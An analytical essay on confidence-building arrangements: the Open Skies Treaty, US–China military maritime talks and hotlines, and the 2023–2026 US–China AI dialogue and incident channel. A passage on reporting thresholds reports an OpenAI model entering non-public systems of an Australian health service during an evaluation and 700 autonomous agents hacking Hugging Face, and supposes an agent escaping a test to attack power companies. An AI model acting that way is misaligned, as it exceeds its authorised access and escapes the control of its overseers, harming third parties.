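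Under the treaty, a country had to give 72 hours' notice before its aircraft arrived and submit a flight plan at least 24 hours before the flight, which gave the host a day to move equipment out of sight. Governments could not send pictures to the ground during a flight, so the pictures were harder to use for an immediate attack. The Soviet Union had refused unlimited photography in 1955, but Russia accepted a fixed number of flights by aircraft it could inspect or supply itself.

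### Ten years of practice flights

The treaty could not enter into force until 20 countries had ratified it, including all those with large quotas. By mid-1995, 22 had done so, but Russia, Belarus and Ukraine had not. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, had submitted the treaty to parliament in September 1994, but he and parliament were deadlocked, and much of the Russian military still saw the flights as spying. Washington was more interested in getting Russia to ratify a treaty on strategic nuclear weapons. Ukraine's parliament approved Open Skies in 2000, after two failed votes. Russia's parliament approved it in 2001, and the treaty entered into force on 1 January 2002.

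The armed forces flew about 350 international trial missions from 1992 to 2001 without waiting for ratification, involving every signatory except Iceland and Kyrgyzstan. *The Treaty on Open Skies* (Clear and Block, 1999) records that in April 1997 a Ukrainian An-30 became the first military aircraft from a former Warsaw Pact country to fly over the United States. The threshold treaty, by contrast, had delayed the exchange of nuclear test data until ratification.

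The trials settled questions that delegates could not resolve by talking. Crews learned that they could seldom fly under low cloud and still obey the limit on camera resolution. Radar with a resolution of 3 metres produced so little information that it might not justify its cost. In 2001 a German and a French test target gave minimum altitudes that differed by 20 percent because their bars were spaced differently. The aircrews found this mismatch before any official flight depended on it, whereas the scientists of 1958 had found a similar one, involving seismographs, only after governments had begun arguing over their report.

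A trial could also show whether a host was able to check an aircraft for hidden sensors. In 1991, Hungarian inspectors examined the Romanian plane in less than three hours. That was encouraging, but their air force had used the same type for decades, and they would have needed longer with an unfamiliar American one.

Successful trial flights could not make a government want the treaty. The Canadian flight in 1990 went well, but both conferences that followed it failed. The later trials were voluntary, and hosts could close some airspace, so a good flight did not prove that the host would keep its promises when it had something to hide. Some trials were more demanding, though. Russia let foreign crews fly over its missile silos, and in June 1999, while the United States was assembling forces for Kosovo, Germany let a Russian crew fly over American bases there.

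The trials may have helped to persuade Russia. It took part in them more often from 1996, and a 2001 paper for its parliament estimated that the treaty flights would add 6 to 7 percent to the information it collected. Russia was especially short of images at the level of detail the treaty allowed. But parliament voted only after Yeltsin had left office, which suggests that Russian politics caused much of the delay.

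### Disputes over borders and distances

From 2002 to 2020 the members made more than 1,500 flights, most of them without controversy, according to Jones. Governments without satellites could buy pictures taken by any member. The United States could show Open Skies pictures in public without revealing what its satellites could do, and the Obama administration used them to document Russian activity in Ukraine. Russia had insisted on the right to supply its own aircraft, but it waived that right for three flights in 2002 and 2003.

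The most serious disputes were about territory. In 2008 Russia recognised Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions of Georgia, as independent states. The treaty prohibited flights within 10 kilometres of the border of a non-member, and Russia applied this rule along its borders with the two regions. Other members objected that accepting the restriction would mean treating the regions as countries. Georgia responded by refusing Russian flights, which violated the treaty.

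The members had to agree each year on how to divide the flight quotas, so a dispute between two of them could stop all flights. For years they avoided a clash by making sure Russia received no flight over Georgia. This failed in 2018, when Georgia withheld its agreement to the whole distribution and nobody flew that year.

Russia also limited flights over Kaliningrad, its territory on the Baltic coast, to 500 kilometres after a Polish crew disrupted civilian air traffic in 2014 by flying back and forth across it. The United States retaliated with limits over Alaska and Hawaii. In February 2020 Russia allowed a flight of about 505 kilometres, which Jones takes as a sign that the dispute may have been close to a solution.

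### The withdrawals

In May 2020 the US secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, announced that the United States would leave the treaty. He accused Russia of violating it "flagrantly and continuously" and of using the flights to choose targets among critical American infrastructure. The second accusation was similar to Moscow's objection to Eisenhower's plan in 1955. The withdrawal took effect on 22 November.

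Jones accepts that Russia had broken or stretched the rules, but thinks the Trump administration used this as an excuse to withdraw. He notes that it had left other agreements, and that the United States had earlier reported only "concerns" about Russian compliance in much the same circumstances. He adds that the United States had insisted in the negotiations that crews could photograph whatever they liked. Jones is not a neutral judge, because he had helped draft Canada's proposals for the treaty and wanted to save it. But the administration could have answered the Russian restrictions with more limits of its own, as it had over Alaska and Hawaii. It could not answer the complaint about targets this way, because photographing them was not a violation.

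Russia at first said it wanted to stay in the treaty. It asked the remaining members to promise not to pass pictures to the United States and to keep letting Russia fly over American bases in Europe. They were reluctant to promise more than the treaty required. In January 2021 Russia announced that it would begin to withdraw, and it left that December, after the Biden administration decided not to rejoin.

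The treaty had survived Russia's war with Georgia in 2008 and the annexation of Crimea in 2014, so hostility alone does not explain its collapse. Unlike the space agreement of 1977, it had no expiry date, but a member could leave at six months' notice. The United States needed the flights less than its allies did because it had satellites. The allies asked it to stay but could not force it to. Once the United States left, Russia lost the right to fly over American territory, which Jones thinks may have been Russia's main reason for taking part.

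The other members kept the treaty in force after 2021, but they can no longer use it to fly over Russia, the country most of them had wanted to photograph.

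## United States–China military talks since 1998

In January 1998 the United States and China agreed to consult regularly on the safety of their ships and aircraft at sea. They were still meeting under it in November 2025, years after the United States and Russia had left the Open Skies Treaty. They did not adopt rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft until 2014, and then only as a political commitment. They have never made a binding agreement with each other on such encounters, and Chinese officials have often left American calls unanswered in a crisis.

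### An obligation to talk

In December 1997 a Chinese naval officer asked Admiral Joseph Prueher, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, what he had been thinking during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96. Prueher replied, "I remember wishing I had your telephone number," according to *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (Kan 2014), a study for the US Congress. The two defence ministries initialled the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement that month and signed it in Beijing on 19 January 1998.

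The *Agreement Between the Department of Defense of the United States of America* (1998), as reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database, provides for annual meetings of delegations led by an admiral or general, and for working groups of specialists to study particular subjects. Both sides must agree on the agenda and on any special meetings.

Winkler, a consultant to the American delegation, recalled in a 2023 article for the U.S. Naval Institute that the delegation took the 1972 agreement with the Soviet Union as its model but avoided the phrase "incidents at sea" because of its Cold War associations. He writes that the 1998 text incorporated many of the 1972 provisions, and the only omission he names is the system of signals between ships. But the two texts are similar mainly in their arrangements for meetings, and the 1998 text has no counterpart to the rules of conduct that the Federation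 of American Scientists lists for 1972.

| Subject | US–Soviet agreement, 1972 | US–China agreement, 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct of ships and aircraft | Specific duties and prohibitions | None; accident avoidance is a possible agenda item |
| Signals between ships | Required | A possible agenda item |
| Notice of dangerous activities | Three to five days, as a rule | None |
| Information on incidents | Through naval attachés | No set procedure |
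| Meetings | Annual | Annual |
| Parties | The two governments | The two defence ministries |

The 1998 agreement is binding in legal form, although Kan describes it as an arrangement "to talk about talking". It uses the words "Parties", "shall" and "enter into force", and it is included in the American treaty series (U.S. Department of State, *Maritime matters, military safety*, 1998). It refers to each side's "obligation" to consult, but this obligation is light because it depends on available funds, and a side that cannot attend only has to notify the other in writing.

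The two sides did not hold their third annual meeting until April 2002, according to the U.S. Department of State (2002). They held their first joint exercise under the agreement, a search and rescue drill, in 2006, and did not meet in 2007. They also disagreed about what the meetings were for. In 2008 the Chinese side wanted to use them to discuss policy differences, and the Americans refused. The U.S. Indo-Pacific Command has since described the talks as a way to increase safety and manage risk, not to resolve disagreements.

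### The collision of April 2001

On 1 April 2001 an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided off the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died. The EP-3 fell about 8,000 feet before its pilot regained control and landed at a military airfield on the island, where Chinese forces detained the 24 crew members for 11 days.

Prueher was by then the US ambassador in Beijing, but he could not get anyone to answer the telephone that Sunday morning. The foreign ministry did not receive him until seven in the evening, almost 12 hours after the collision. Darryl Johnson, who handled the crisis at the State Department, describes the delay in ADST's oral history *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016). Johnson later heard that most of China's senior leaders had been out of town planting trees.

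China's foreign ministry said that American officials could see the crew on the second day, but officers on Hainan kept them waiting until late on the third. Johnson concluded that the ministry's commitments did not necessarily apply to the military. He also recalled that the negotiations almost stopped when President Jiang Zemin left for Latin America, because the leadership had not delegated the matter to anyone. According to Mulvenon's *Civil-Military Relations and the EP-3 Crisis*, most analysts thought the military controlled what Chinese leaders learned about the collision, which would have limited what the diplomats could do.

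Each government blamed the other. Scoop's *US Navy Admiral Describes Aircraft Incident* (2001) reports that Admiral Dennis Blair, Prueher's successor in the Pacific, said the fighter had bumped the wing of the larger, slower American plane. Chinese diplomats told Prueher that the American plane had run into the fighter. Prueher, a former naval aviator, answered that a slower aircraft cannot overtake a faster one. PBS NewsHour's *No Progress in Talks with China* (2001) reports that at talks on 18 April, Chinese officials said they had evidence that the EP-3 had swerved sharply. Prueher's argument about speed does not address a swerve, although Johnson says the EP-3 was on autopilot to avoid any unexpected movement.

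China also complained that the EP-3 had landed without permission. Its legal argument was stronger here, because the Chicago Convention on civil aviation forbids military aircraft to land in another country without authorisation, as ASIL's *United States Reconnaisance Aircraft Collision with Chinese Jet* explains. The Americans replied that the crew had sent a distress call, but could not prove that anyone on Hainan had received it.

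The crisis ended with a letter from Prueher to the Chinese foreign minister, which the two sides negotiated line by line. In it, the United States said it was sorry for the pilot's death and that the base had not received the distress call, but accepted no blame for the collision. The 1998 agreement was of little use in the first hours of the crisis because it provided no line for urgent messages and contained no rule that either side could accuse the other of breaking.

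Clear rules might not have prevented the collision either. Kan reports that Chinese pilots began intercepting American surveillance flights aggressively in December 2000. Washington had protested after a Chinese pilot flew so close to the same EP-3 that its crew could read the email address he was holding up. The Chinese military therefore knew that the Americans considered such flying dangerous.

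The interceptions stemmed from a dispute over the law of the sea. A coastal state's territory extends 12 nautical miles from its shore, and its exclusive economic zone, where it has rights over fish and other resources, extends to 200. China claims it can also refuse foreign military activity in this zone, while the United States claims its ships and aircraft can pass through freely. The EP-3 was between the two limits when the fighter hit it.

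### A telephone line between the defence ministries

Presidents Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin agreed to set up a secure telephone link in 1998, but it didn't guarantee that they would talk. Jiang refused to take Clinton's call for several days after NATO mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, according to *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026).

After preliminary talks in 2003, American officials formally proposed a hotline between the two defence ministries in February 2004. China showed no interest until June 2007, and the two sides signed an agreement in February 2008. By comparison, the Washington–Moscow hotline had taken about six months from the American offer to signature.

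Admiral Timothy Keating, then the American commander in the Pacific, first used the defense telephone line in May 2008 to discuss two planes carrying earthquake relief to Sichuan. Defense Secretary Robert Gates did not use it in March 2009, when Chinese vessels harassed American surveillance ships. Kan writes that the Chinese military did not agree to actually use the line until May 2011. American officials later began using it for routine conversations as well as emergencies.

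The line worked well in autumn 2020, when Chinese leaders feared that President Donald Trump might start a crisis before the American election. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, called his Chinese counterpart and reassured him. Freeman and McFarland partly credit track 2 contacts, through which the Pentagon had learned of the Chinese concerns.

### Rules that do not bind

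For years both countries had reasons not to copy the Soviet agreement more closely. The U.S. Indo-Pacific Command noted in 2014 that China objected because doing so would imply a hostile relationship like the one between Washington and Moscow. Admiral Gary Roughead, the head of the U.S. Navy, made a similar objection in 2011 and added that China should follow the same rules as every other navy instead of having its own agreement.

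In June 2013 President Xi Jinping proposed to President Barack Obama that the two sides discuss notifying each other of major military activities and rules of behaviour for ships and aircraft. In April 2014, the Chinese navy and other Pacific navies approved a code for unplanned encounters at sea, which China had blocked in 2012. gCaptain's *Pacific accord on maritime code could help prevent conflicts* describes it as a voluntary handbook of manoeuvres, coloured flares and English phrases. In August 2014 the Chinese military dangerously confronted an American P-8 patrol aircraft over the South China Sea. According to The National Interest's *MOUs*, the incident pushed American officials to get results before a summit that November.

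The two ministries signed two memoranda shortly before the summit, one on notifying each other of major military activities and one on safe encounters. Under an annex on ships, crews should avoid simulating attacks by aiming guns, radars or torpedo tubes, a rule that Winkler traces to the 1972 agreement with the Soviet Union. Ten months later, the two sides added rules for aircraft in a supplement, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2015). The Soviet agreement had covered both ships and aircraft from the start, but the United States and China covered both only after more than 17 years of consultation.

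Freeman and McFarland describe the memoranda as non-binding, and the wording supports this. The preamble in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2014) calls the ministries "Sides", while the 1998 agreement called them "Parties". The two countries therefore have a binding agreement from 1998, but their rules of conduct appear only in the non-binding memoranda. The international regulations on preventing collisions also bind both countries, but these apply to all ships and were not written for rival navies.

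The 1998 agreement contributed to the memoranda. Winkler reports that one of its working groups had been discussing the subject, and the two sides used the agreement's meetings to develop the rules further. But those meetings had been available since 1998, so Xi's proposal, the P-8 encounter and the summit better explain why the ministries signed in 2014.

Zhou (2015), in *A Good Beginning, But Only Halfway Done*, wrote that with the memorandum on encounters, the two militaries had for the first time managed to agree on confidence-building measures. Zhou, a Chinese officer, evidently did not count the 1998 agreement. The new rules did not end the confrontations. In 2016 the crew of a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone, acknowledged radio requests for its return, and then ignored them. Winkler still saw repeated confrontations in 2023.

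### Suspending talks as a penalty

China has repeatedly suspended military contacts to show displeasure, including after American arms sales to Taiwan in 2008 and 2010. After Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, Beijing halted telephone calls between regional commanders and meetings on defence policy and maritime safety, as the South China Morning Post's *Xi-Biden talks help restore US-China defence dialogues* reports. During the crisis, neither Milley nor Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin could reach his Chinese counterpart.

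After American forces shot down a Chinese balloon that had entered American airspace in February 2023, the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe, refused a call from Austin. His ministry said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for dialogue. That June, at a gathering of Asian military leaders, Austin got only a brief exchange with the Chinese minister at a dinner, according to The Express Tribune.

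Xi agreed to reopen the channels when he met President Joe Biden in November 2023, and the talks resumed in 2024. According to the Daily Tribune's *China, U.S. meet as tensions simmer* (2025), the two sides met in Hawaii in November 2025 for the annual session under the 1998 agreement, and the Chinese embassy called the session "productive".

The United States has also suspended or reduced military contacts as a penalty. It suspended them in 1989 after the Chinese army killed protesters in Beijing, and cut them back after the collision in 2001. In 1985, after an American officer was killed in East Germany, it postponed the naval review with the Soviet Union by six months. But in recent decades Washington has usually been the side asking for talks, so Beijing has less to lose from suspending them. Kan notes the argument that American officials gave the Chinese military leverage by treating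 the contacts as important.

Winkler attributes the suspensions partly to the fact that the 1998 agreement binds only two ministries, and he recommends an agreement between the governments. But he also reports that China's central government ordered the suspensions, and it could stop attending meetings under a higher-ranking agreement too. China's armed forces have shown less sign than the Soviet navy did of valuing the talks for their own sake.

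### Seatbelts for speeders

Chinese and American officials also disagree about what should come first. Chen Zhou, a researcher at the Chinese military's academy, said in 2011 that Western militaries want transparency before they trust a partner, while China's wants trust first. Freeman and McFarland write that Beijing thinks the real cause of instability is that Washington does not accept China's political system or respect its core interests, and sees crisis channels as a distraction from that. Moscow similarly insisted on disarmament before a hotline until 1963.

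Chinese leaders also fear that safety rules would make it easier for American forces to operate near China. Freeman and McFarland compare such rules to seatbelts for speeding drivers, who might then drive faster. At a meeting in October 2010, Chinese officers rejected the idea that a collision could be an accident, arguing that the Americans would be at fault for being there. Randy Schriver, a former American official, concluded that China was more interested in stopping the surveillance than in making it safer.

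This explains why China signed rules but did little to make encounters safer. It may become less persuasive as the Chinese navy operates further from home. In 2012 Chinese ships operated in the American economic zones around Hawaii and Guam, and in 2014 China sent a spy ship to watch an American-led exercise in which its own navy was taking part. China's own growing surveillance may have made it more willing to accept the memoranda of 2014, as with the Soviet Union before 1972.

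Some Chinese scholars instead emphasise the imbalance of forces. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that the United States and the Soviet Union were militarily balanced, whereas China is weaker than the United States and cannot be as open. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University says that Beijing puts secrecy and the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack ahead of reassuring its rival. These are good reasons to refuse inspections, but weaker reasons not to answer a telephone, which reveals much less. Weakness also seems to have made the Soviet navy keener on an agreement that made the two sides look equal, and Zhou made a similar argument for the 2014 memorandum.

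The Chinese chain of command causes a more practical problem. Freeman and McFarland explain that nobody wants to speak to the Americans until the top leaders have decided on a response, which may take days. A junior official who spoke sooner could be accused of being under foreign influence. This explanation fits the delays of 2001, but not the refusal of February 2023, for which the defence ministry gave a political reason. For delays like those of 2001, Freeman and McFarland support a text line on which an officer could acknowledge a message without replying to it.

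They also argue that Chinese strategists see a crisis as a chance to gain an advantage, so a quick call to calm it may not be in China's interest. The successful call of 2020 fits this argument, because Chinese leaders then feared an American attack and wanted to know what the United States intended. However, most accounts of the unanswered calls come from American officials, who could not see what was happening on the Chinese side.

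### The memorandum promised in September 2026

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in November 2025 that the two countries would set up military channels "to deconflict and de-escalate" problems. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi met in Washington ten months later and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, along with a separate channel for AI incidents. The two militaries were to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

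A crisis communications working group that the two sides set up in 2020 met in Washington on 2–3 November 2026. The senior participants, a Pentagon director for China and a Chinese senior colonel, discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). The Pentagon called the meeting annual, but the Chinese defence ministry counted it as only the fourth, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026).

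In mid-November the two sides were still negotiating the memorandum and hoped to reach agreement before a summit in Shenzhen. *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (Церковный, 2026), a Russian report based on the South China Morning Post, attributes the delay this time to disagreements within the US administration. China's statement on the September summit gave few details, so it is unclear whether the memorandum would be binding or require either side to answer a call.

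## United States–China talks on AI, 2023–2026

At the summit where they promised a military crisis memorandum in September 2026, the United States and China also agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and open a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Their presidents had first agreed to official talks on AI in November 2023, but officials had held only two sessions since. The two governments announced the new agreement in separate texts, neither of which defines an incident.

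### Scientists' meetings and two summits in 2023

American and Chinese experts began discussing AI before their governments did. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run track 2 talks on AI and national security since 2019. In October 2023 computer scientists began another series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, near Oxford. Participants included Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China, both winners of the Turing Award. The group met again in Beijing in March 2024, in Venice that September and in Shanghai in July 2025.

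In Beijing the scientists listed things that no AI system should do, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, helping people design weapons of mass destruction, or carrying out serious cyberattacks on its own. In Venice they urged governments to agree on how to prepare for AI emergencies. The incident channel of 2026 resembles that request, but American and Chinese officials already knew about hotlines, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the scientists brought it about. No government had to answer the two statements, so the scientists had less influence than the experts of 1958, whose governments had sent them and could hardly ignore their report.

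On 1 November 2023 the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union agreed on a declaration at an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. They accepted that the most advanced models could cause catastrophic harm and made a general political commitment to work together on understanding the risks. The next day a smaller group of governments backed testing new models before release, but China was not among them.

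Two weeks later, on 15 November, Presidents Biden and Xi met near San Francisco and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. Xi also agreed to reopen military channels. The AI talks were therefore part of a general improvement in relations, and the Bletchley declaration may not have caused them.

### One session in Geneva and a statement on nuclear weapons

Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after the presidents' meeting. The American delegation came mainly from the White House and the State Department, and the Chinese delegation was led by a Foreign Ministry official responsible for North America. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese delegates objected to American restrictions on their country's AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and did not meet again on the subject before Biden left office.

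The Geneva session was a first contact that either side could abandon without losing much, and neither followed it up. The two delegations also wanted to discuss different things. American officials wanted to talk about what people might do with AI, while China saw American export controls on advanced chips as a large part of the problem, and Washington did not intend to negotiate those controls.

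On 16 November 2024, at a summit in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments reported this, making it a joint political commitment. By Downs and colleagues' measure it was shallow, at least for the United States, which had already declared in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review that it would keep a human "in the loop" for such decisions. The statement did not rule out using AI to detect an incoming attack or to advise a president on how to respond, and neither side offered any verification. But the leaders made this commitment on military AI after a single official session and before their governments had begun exchanging information on the subject.

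### From the Beijing summit to a bank's headquarters

Trump and Xi returned to the idea of an AI dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold one between their governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the leaders discussed the dialogue but did not formalise it. Both accounts could be right if the presidents agreed in principle and left the date and format for later.

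In July the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the coming session as the first AI dialogue under the Trump administration. The session took place in New York on 20 September, four days before Xi was due at the White House. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters. The bank had lent the space because security for the UN General Assembly was about to close much of the area.

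Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. "We want a shared vision of common goals and common threats," he told reporters, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). According to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), Bessent presented the idea as a communication channel, not as anything like a treaty. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei had earlier reported that the Americans also planned to raise cyberattacks by AI and the misuse of AI agents, and to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats.

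Chinese officials said less. Li said the talks had been "not bad" and confirmed that AI had come up, but Beijing did not say whether it accepted the American proposal. Bessent told reporters that the two sides now had a dialogue and might meet again in about two months, although they had not set a date or place.

The AI session was part of a round of trade talks that also covered tariff cuts and new councils on trade and investment. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce called the session the first AI dialogue held under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism.

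This arrangement had practical advantages. The trade negotiators already met regularly and had direct access to their presidents, whereas the 2024 Geneva session had no regular meetings to sustain it. But trade officials do not run AI laboratories or defend computer networks, so they may promise warnings that other people would have to supply. The Soviet scientists who promised satellite data in 1962 had a similar problem. The arrangement also ties the AI talks to the state of the trade relationship. A tariff truce and China's suspension of export controls on rare earths, minerals that electronics makers need, were due to end on 10 November. The two presidents extended the trade truce by two months at their September summit.

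### Two announcements of one agreement

At the White House on 24 September, Xi said that the two countries could continue their dialogue on AI and jointly prevent its misuse. He added that AI "must be kept under human control", according to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Trump resisted new curbs on the technology.

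The White House released its account of the AI agreement late on 25 September, and China published its own the next day. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the American fact sheet, and Xinhua summarised the Chinese version.

| Subject | White House | Chinese accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the forum | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
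| Purpose | To exchange views on SI's risks and benefits | To exchange views on AI's risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |
| Choice of term | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Xinhua wrote "AI" and did not mention an agreement on the term |

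The American and Chinese accounts agree on nearly everything except what to call the technology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Chinese officials and state media kept using "AI". The next day, Foreign Minister Wang Yi told reporters that the presidents had agreed to make good use of their "AI dialogue mechanisms", according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026).

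The difference may be harmless, since the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. But researchers normally use the word for AI far more capable than any human. An official who read the American text that way could conclude that the channel did not cover an accident involving an ordinary model. The governments could avoid a dispute like the one over seismographs after the 1958 conference by listing the systems they mean, but they had not published a list by early December.

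Both governments also promised less than Bessent had proposed in New York. He had asked that each side be expected to notify the other of serious incidents. In the September texts, the governments promised only a channel they could use to do so. The 1963 hotline memorandum also let the two leaders decide whether to use the line, but it was at least signed, and its terms on the equipment were binding.

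The White House also wanted to limit what the dialogue might become. Michael Kratsios, who directs its Office of Science and Technology Policy, supported talking to China but rejected international control of AI, writing that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

### Warnings, testing and human judgment

Bessent gave the fullest account of American aims on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings (ChinaTechNews.com, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

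- Warnings: The two countries were setting up a direct channel so that either could promptly alert the other to a serious incident. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a Russian state outlet's report, describes the channel as still being established.
- Testing: The United States expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before their release.
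- Human oversight: They would also exchange practices for keeping human judgment in command of the technology.

China's public summary of the dialogue did not list testing or human oversight as areas of work, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Oversight is probably the easier subject to agree on in general terms, since Xi had said in September that humans must control AI. Testing would require more from both sides. A government can describe how it organises tests without revealing much, but a useful comparison of results would show what a model can do and where its safeguards fail. Such a comparison would also depend on companies, which do most of the testing and know the most about their own models.

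### The Shenzhen summit and the missing November round

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that their approaches still differed, with Trump warning that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi calling for human control. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC afterwards that both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition". He also said that day that he would not allow strong regulations meant to control AI.

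Bessent was more specific the next day, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement extends the 2024 statement from nuclear weapons to military operations in general, if Beijing understands it the same way.

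However, Bessent's two descriptions differ in scope, because many military decisions that involve AI, such as which drone to send to photograph a road, are not major actions. "Involved" is also vague. It could mean that an officer approves each strike, or that an officer approves a list of targets in the morning and leaves the timing to a machine. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the arrangement will work. The only detailed account comes from the American side. The arrangement was therefore at most a political commitment whose terms the public could not read.

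The governments had promised to hold another exchange under the AI dialogue in November. EconoTimes reported on 17 November that they had announced no separate date for it. No public report of a session had appeared by early December, though officials may have met privately. They may also count the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange, since Bessent had said beforehand that the summit would advance the dialogue. If so, the dialogue has yet to hold a separate session for specialists.

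### Which incidents count, and who would answer?

The September and November reports leave open at least three practical questions about the channel. The first is which incidents each side should report. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted at once that neither government had set a threshold or said what a notification would contain.

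Two incidents from the summer of 2026 show why the reporting threshold matters. In June, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records. In July, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents, acting autonomously, hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Washington might not have had to report either incident under a rule that covered only threats to Chinese or American national security, but a rule that covered any serious loss of control over a model could have applied to both. The Australian government would have needed a separate warning in any case, because the channel includes only China and the United States.

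Without a shared threshold for reporting incidents, a government that receives no warning cannot tell whether nothing happened or whether its rival considered the event too minor to mention. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, worries about a more dangerous misunderstanding, in which one side mistakes a technical failure for an attack. If an American AI agent escaped from a test and began breaking into Chinese power companies, Chinese officials would see an intrusion from the United States and would have to decide quickly whether anyone had ordered it.

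A warning could help at that point, but only if somebody received and believed it. The governments have not said who would staff the channel, whereas the 1963 hotline annex specified details such as the cable route and a year's supply of spare parts. Bessent led the talks that created the channel, but a cyber defence agency or an AI safety institute would be more likely to understand a technical alert. A company might notice the incident first, and Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore considers the private sector's absence an important gap.

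The third gap is that, although Bessent spoke of prompt warnings, neither government has published a deadline for acknowledging one or said what should happen next. This is a serious omission given the delays in past US–China crises. Ambassador Prueher waited about 12 hours in 2001, and an AI agent could do a great deal of damage in that time.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University is more hopeful, arguing that a notification mechanism does not require strategic trust, only that both countries recognize they are vulnerable. Designated contacts, emergency procedures and a common way to classify incidents would help officials establish the facts early in a crisis. This is a sound case for a working channel, but the two governments had not yet made those parts public. Harjani agrees that the mechanism would be an easily achievable confidence-building measure, and mainly doubts whether the two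 sides would use it well.

### Chips, rented computers and copied models

Greer said in New York that export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were not part of the talks. Stanciuc describes these controls as the subject Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. China nevertheless accepted the dialogue and the incident channel a few days later. It had stopped making the talks conditional on the export controls, at least for the time being, much as the Soviet Union in April 1963 stopped making the hotline conditional on disarmament.

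China wanted lower tariffs and a longer truce, and the AI dialogue was part of the same negotiations. Each government was considering tariff cuts on about $30 billion of the other's goods. China may have accepted the dialogue partly as a small concession to help the rest of the talks along. If so, its acceptance is weak evidence of how much it values the dialogue itself.

The dispute over chips grew worse on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, when the US Commerce Department announced further restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. Chinese companies had been able to use chips they could not import by renting computing power from data centres abroad. The new restrictions also covered chips in those data centres, AsiaOne reports. Bessent said after the summit that remote access "has been curtailed".

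The presidents met anyway. The AI contact had therefore survived a new restriction on one of the things China cared about most, but only for a few days, too short a time to show that it would last. Beijing might still respond by delaying the dialogue, as it has done with military talks after arms sales to Taiwan. Outsiders might not notice a delay, because the date of the November round had never been public.

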